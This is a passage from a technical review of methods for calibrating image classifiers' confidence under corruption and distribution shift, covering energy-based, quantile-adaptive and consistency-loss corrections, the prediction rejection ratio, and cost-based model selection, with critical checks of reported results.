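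Kim and Kwon instead let the temperature depend on the image, using a quantity called the free energy. For logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ it is

$$F(x) = -\ln \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}.$$

The energy is low when the logits are large. It contains information that confidence discards: logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same confidence as logits of 7, 6 and 5, but the energy is −2.4 in one case and −7.4 in the other. Kim and Kwon found that right answers tend to have lower energy than wrong ones, and that energy rises as images become more corrupted. Their method has four steps:

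1. Fit an ordinary temperature $T_0$ on clean validation images.
2. Compute the energy of those images and of some unrelated pictures, such as photographs of textures, which belong to none of the classes and therefore count as wrong answers.
3. Fit one bell curve, $P_{\text{right}}$, to the energies of the right answers and another, $P_{\text{wrong}}$, to those of the wrong answers.
4. Give each new image the temperature

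$$T(x) = T_0 - \theta_1 P_{\text{right}}(F(x)) + \theta_2 P_{\text{wrong}}(F(x)).$$

Minimising the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels on the images from step 2 gives $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. An image whose energy is typical of errors gets a higher temperature and so a lower confidence, but no image's predicted class changes.

These are the ECEs on ImageNet, averaged over clean images and all five severities of ImageNet-C:

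| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Energy-based scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DenseNet-201 | 6.99% | 5.49% | 4.92% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.32% | 5.57% | 5.31% |
| ViT-B/32 | 9.53% | – | 7.55% |
| ViT-B/16 | 8.73% | – | 8.45% |
| Swin-T | 9.91% | – | 8.90% |

The gains are modest, and for ViT-B/16 very small. Kim and Kwon list no temperature-scaling results for the transformers, so it is unclear whether using energy improves on temperature scaling for them. Without the unrelated pictures, the energy-based method gave the two CNNs ECEs of 5.49 and 5.57 percent, the same as temperature scaling. Its advantage over temperature scaling on ImageNet therefore came from the unrelated pictures, which the classifiers were certain to get wrong. Those pictures mattered much more on ImageNet-R, where DenseNet-201's ECE was 24.4 percent with temperature scaling and 15.2 percent with the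 energy-based method.

Tomani and colleagues proposed density-aware calibration in 2023. As Kim and Kwon describe it, the method estimates uncertainty from the outputs of several layers instead of only the last, and it runs before an ordinary correction. Kim and Kwon combined it with three corrections for DenseNet-201 and measured the average ECE on ImageNet-C. One of these corrections, ensemble temperature scaling, blends the rescaled probabilities with the original ones and with equal probabilities for all classes.

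| Correction | Alone | With density-aware calibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.84% | – |
| Ensemble temperature scaling | 7.34% | 5.07% |
| Splines | 8.05% | 5.96% |
| Energy-based scaling | 4.96% | 5.72% |

Two corrections fitted on clean images were worse than no correction, but density-aware calibration made them better than no correction. These numbers conflict with Kim and Kwon's main results, in which ensemble temperature scaling had an average ECE of 5.49 percent over the clean and corrupted images together. If its average was 7.34 percent on the corrupted images, its ECE on the clean ones would have to be negative, which is impossible. The two sets of results must therefore come from different set-ups, so small differences between the methods mean little. The comparison includes no transformer.

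Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, use a simpler rule. They sort the clean calibration images by confidence and let $q(x)$ be the share of them whose confidence is no higher than that of image $x$. The temperature is then

$$T(x) = a\,(1 - q(x)) + b,$$

with two positive numbers $a$ and $b$ chosen to maximise the likelihood of the true labels. With $a = b = 1$, an image more confident than 90 percent of the calibration set gets a temperature of 1.1, and one more confident than only 10 percent gets 1.9.

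On clean ImageNet images, this lowered ResNet-50's ECE to 1.6 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for temperature scaling, and ViT-B's to 2.5 percent, compared with 3.3. The test under corruption used a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100-C, with all corrections fitted on clean images:

| Severity | No correction | Temperature scaling | Quantile-adaptive scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15.7% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
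| 2 | 19.0% | 16.8% | 4.2% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 23.6% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 33.0% | 29.3% | 9.9% |

This is a large improvement for a method with only two fitted numbers. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute it to corruption changing the level of confidence but mostly keeping the order of the images. But the method ranks each new image against the clean calibration set, so when noise lowers confidence, the rank falls and the temperature rises. The method probably works because it most strongly softens low-confidence predictions, which corruption makes common.

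The results also cover only the easier of the two cases, an overconfident network. As expected, ordinary temperature scaling helped this ViT at every severity. EVA had the opposite problem, and it is unknown whether the quantile rule would avoid it. A more flexible rule did not help under corruption. When ten separately fitted segments replaced the straight line, ECE stayed at about 2.3 percent on clean images but rose from 9.9 to 10.6 percent at severity 5.

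### Learning from unlabelled images of the new kind

Sometimes a user has many degraded images but no labels for them. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, start by asking when calibration survives a change in the images. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the network's answer for image $x$ is right. If the network is calibrated on the old images, it stays calibrated on the new ones exactly when

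$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[r(X) \mid \hat{p} = p\right] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[r(X) \mid \hat{p} = p\right] \quad \text{for every confidence } p.$$

Both sides are the accuracy at confidence $p$. The two sets of images can look completely different, as long as answers given with, for example, 80 percent confidence are right equally often in both.

To turn this into a training method, Dong and colleagues attach a small extra classifier to the network's internal features and train it on labelled images to predict whether the network's answer is right. They sort old and new images into confidence bins, average the extra classifier's estimates in each bin, and penalise the difference:

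$$L = \sum_{j} w_j \left|\hat{r}_{\text{old},j} - \hat{r}_{\text{new},j}\right|$$

Here $w_j$ is the share of new images in bin $j$. The network trains on this penalty together with the usual classification loss, so unlike the other methods, this one changes the network's weights and can change its predictions.

The largest test covered the shift from ImageNet photographs to ImageNet-Sketch drawings. The last column shows a correction trained with the drawings' true labels, which a user would not normally have.

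| Network | No correction | Temperature scaling | Expectation consistency | With the true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-152 | 64.3% | 62.8% | 14.6% | 1.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| ViT-L | 55.8% | 53.7% | 12.9% | 1.5% |

Accuracy rose by about one point in each case. The method removed most of the calibration error in both CNNs and the transformer, but that error was very high to begin with. Pinto and colleagues measured an ECE of 10.7 percent on the same drawings for an ordinary pretrained ViT-L/16 without correction. Choosing a better checkpoint might have reduced the error as much as the new loss did.

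The extra classifier is also a weak point because it is trained on labelled photographs and may overestimate how often the network is right about drawings. The penalty can then be small even though accuracy differs. Drawings are also not a common corruption, and the ImageNet-scale results do not include noise, blur or fog.

### Can confidence pick out the errors?

A hospital might let a network answer when it is confident and send the remaining images to a doctor. This works only if errors are concentrated among low-confidence answers. Low ECE does not guarantee that. The classifier in the earlier example has low ECE but gives every image the same confidence.

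Pinto and colleagues measured this ability with the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Suppose a person who never errs takes over images one at a time, starting with the lowest confidence. Plot the errors that remain against the share of images handed over, and let $A$ be the area under the curve. The PRR compares the network's curve with two others, one for handing over images at random and one for handing over all the errors first:

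$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{network}}}{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{perfect}}}$$

The PRR is 1 for perfect rejection, 0 for random rejection and negative if wrong answers tend to have higher confidence than right ones. Working out the areas gives $\text{PRR} = 2P - 1$, where $P$ is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A PRR of 76 percent therefore means that the right answer has higher confidence in 88 percent of such pairs. The formula does not include accuracy directly, so an inaccurate network can have a high PRR.

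These are some of the results for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21k, in percent:

| Network | Clean: ECE | Clean: PRR | Sketch: ECE | Sketch: PRR | ImageNet-R: ECE | ImageNet-R: PRR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-B | 2.9 | 73.4 | 8.9 | 67.4 | 2.6 | −39.9 |
| ConvNeXt-XL | 2.4 | 74.4 | 11.2 | 69.3 | 2.9 | −19.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.4 | 74.2 | 13.0 | 63.9 | 5.2 | −46.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 1.8 | 76.0 | 10.7 | 69.8 | 3.1 | −34.1 |
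| Swin-B | 8.4 | 72.0 | 7.8 | 64.2 | 2.2 | −33.0 |
| Swin-L | 5.5 | 72.9 | 8.7 | 63.5 | 2.1 | +36.5 |

On clean images, the PRRs differ by at most four points, although the largest ECE is six times the smallest. On the drawings, Swin-B has the lowest ECE, but the confidence scores of ConvNeXt-XL and ViT-L/16 better separate right answers from wrong ones. Neither CNNs nor transformers are consistently better.

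On ImageNet-R, twelve of the thirteen networks that Pinto and colleagues tested had a negative PRR, including several with an ECE of only 2 to 3 percent. The researchers conclude that these networks make wrong predictions with high confidence and that ECE does not detect this.

The two measurements are hard to reconcile, however. If ECE is low, accuracy in each bin is close to confidence, so the more confident bins must contain a larger share of right answers. Leaving aside the order of images within a bin, a network with overall accuracy $a$ must satisfy

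$$\text{PRR} \ge -\frac{\text{ECE}}{a(1-a)}.$$

ConvNeXt-B has a reported PRR of −39.9 percent on ImageNet-R, but with its accuracy of 62.5 percent, the PRR should be no lower than about −11 percent. With 15 bins of equal size, the order within bins could lower this limit by at most seven points, to about −18 percent.

The PRRs on ImageNet-R are also unstable. When Pinto and colleagues prepared the images slightly differently, Swin-L's PRR fell from +36.5 to −25.4 percent on ImageNet-R and from +56.5 to −10.8 percent on ImageNet-A. Its accuracy and ECE on ImageNet-R barely changed. On the three datasets with all 1,000 classes, its PRR changed by less than half a point. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each use only 200 of the classes, so the cause may be a mistake in handling the reduced set. Until someone recomputes these values, they are poor evidence that well-calibrated networks are more confident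 when wrong.

Correcting confidence does little for rejection. With two classes, temperature scaling doesn't change how images rank by confidence, and with 1,000 classes it usually changes the ranking only a little. The quantile rule gives less confident images higher temperatures, which also preserves the ranking with two classes. Energy-based scaling can change the ranking, but the gain was small in a related test by Kim and Kwon, which used DenseNet-201's confidence to separate ImageNet photographs from textures. The chance of correctly ranking a random pair of one photograph and one texture was 81.4 percent without correction, 81.7 percent with temperature scaling and 82.3 percent with their method.

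### Accuracy, calibration and cost

Minderer and colleagues asked which of two networks a user should prefer if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. They assumed that a wrong answer has one cost, $c_{\text{error}}$, and handing an image over has another, $c_{\text{abstain}}$. If a network hands over a share $h$ of the images and has error rate $e_h$ on the others, the average cost per image is

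$$h\,c_{\text{abstain}} + (1-h)\,e_h\,c_{\text{error}}.$$

In one study's comparison of two BiT networks, the large R152x4 had a classification error eight points lower than the small R50x1, but its ECE was 0.9 points higher. R152x4 still had the lower cost at every cost ratio tested, as long as it handed over no more than about 70 percent of the images. The same held in the other model families, so the study recommends choosing the most accurate network in a family for this kind of use.

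The advice is sound for networks that differ this much in accuracy, but the comparison barely tests calibration. Both networks hand over the same share of images and incur the same penalty for doing so, so only their error rates on the remaining images can differ. Those rates depend on accuracy and on how well confidence ranks the images, so halving all of a network's confidence values would not change its score.

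Calibration matters when the user sets a confidence threshold in advance. If an error is ten times as bad as handing over an image, the network should answer only when its chance of being right is above 90 percent. Suppose an underconfident network assigns 85 percent confidence to clean images that it classifies correctly 94 percent of the time. It hands them over, with a loss of 1 each, although answering would give an average loss of 0.6. Now suppose that, after recalibration on clean images, it assigns 92 percent confidence to foggy images that it classifies correctly only 80 percent of the time. It answers, with an average loss of 2 instead of 1. With these losses, overconfidence on degraded images is the worse mistake, and raising the confidence of an underconfident network makes such overconfidence more likely.

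### What to measure before choosing a network

Accuracy on the expected kinds of degradation is the first criterion for choosing a classifier, because in Minderer and colleagues' analysis, large differences in accuracy outweighed small differences in calibration. Published ImageNet-C averages are a start, but a classifier for a camera that mostly produces motion blur needs testing on motion blur.

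The next step is to measure the signed calibration error separately for clean images and for each important type and severity of corruption, because pooling them would let opposite errors cancel. A few hundred labelled images per condition are enough for a rough estimate. With 400 images and an accuracy of 80 percent, the measured accuracy typically varies by about two points by chance. That is precise enough to detect a ten-point gap between confidence and accuracy, but not to tell which of two similar networks is better calibrated.

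Hekler and colleagues recommend temperature scaling for ConvNeXt. This is reasonable for clean or mildly degraded images, but it worsened calibration on ImageNet-A. A user who expects images like those in ImageNet-A should compare the network with and without temperature scaling on such images, or fit the temperature on a labelled mixture that resembles the images in use.

The most direct way to test rejection is to fix the confidence threshold, then count how many degraded images the network still classifies and how many of those it gets wrong. A network may achieve a low error rate by rejecting most foggy images, which is of little use if nobody has time to review them.
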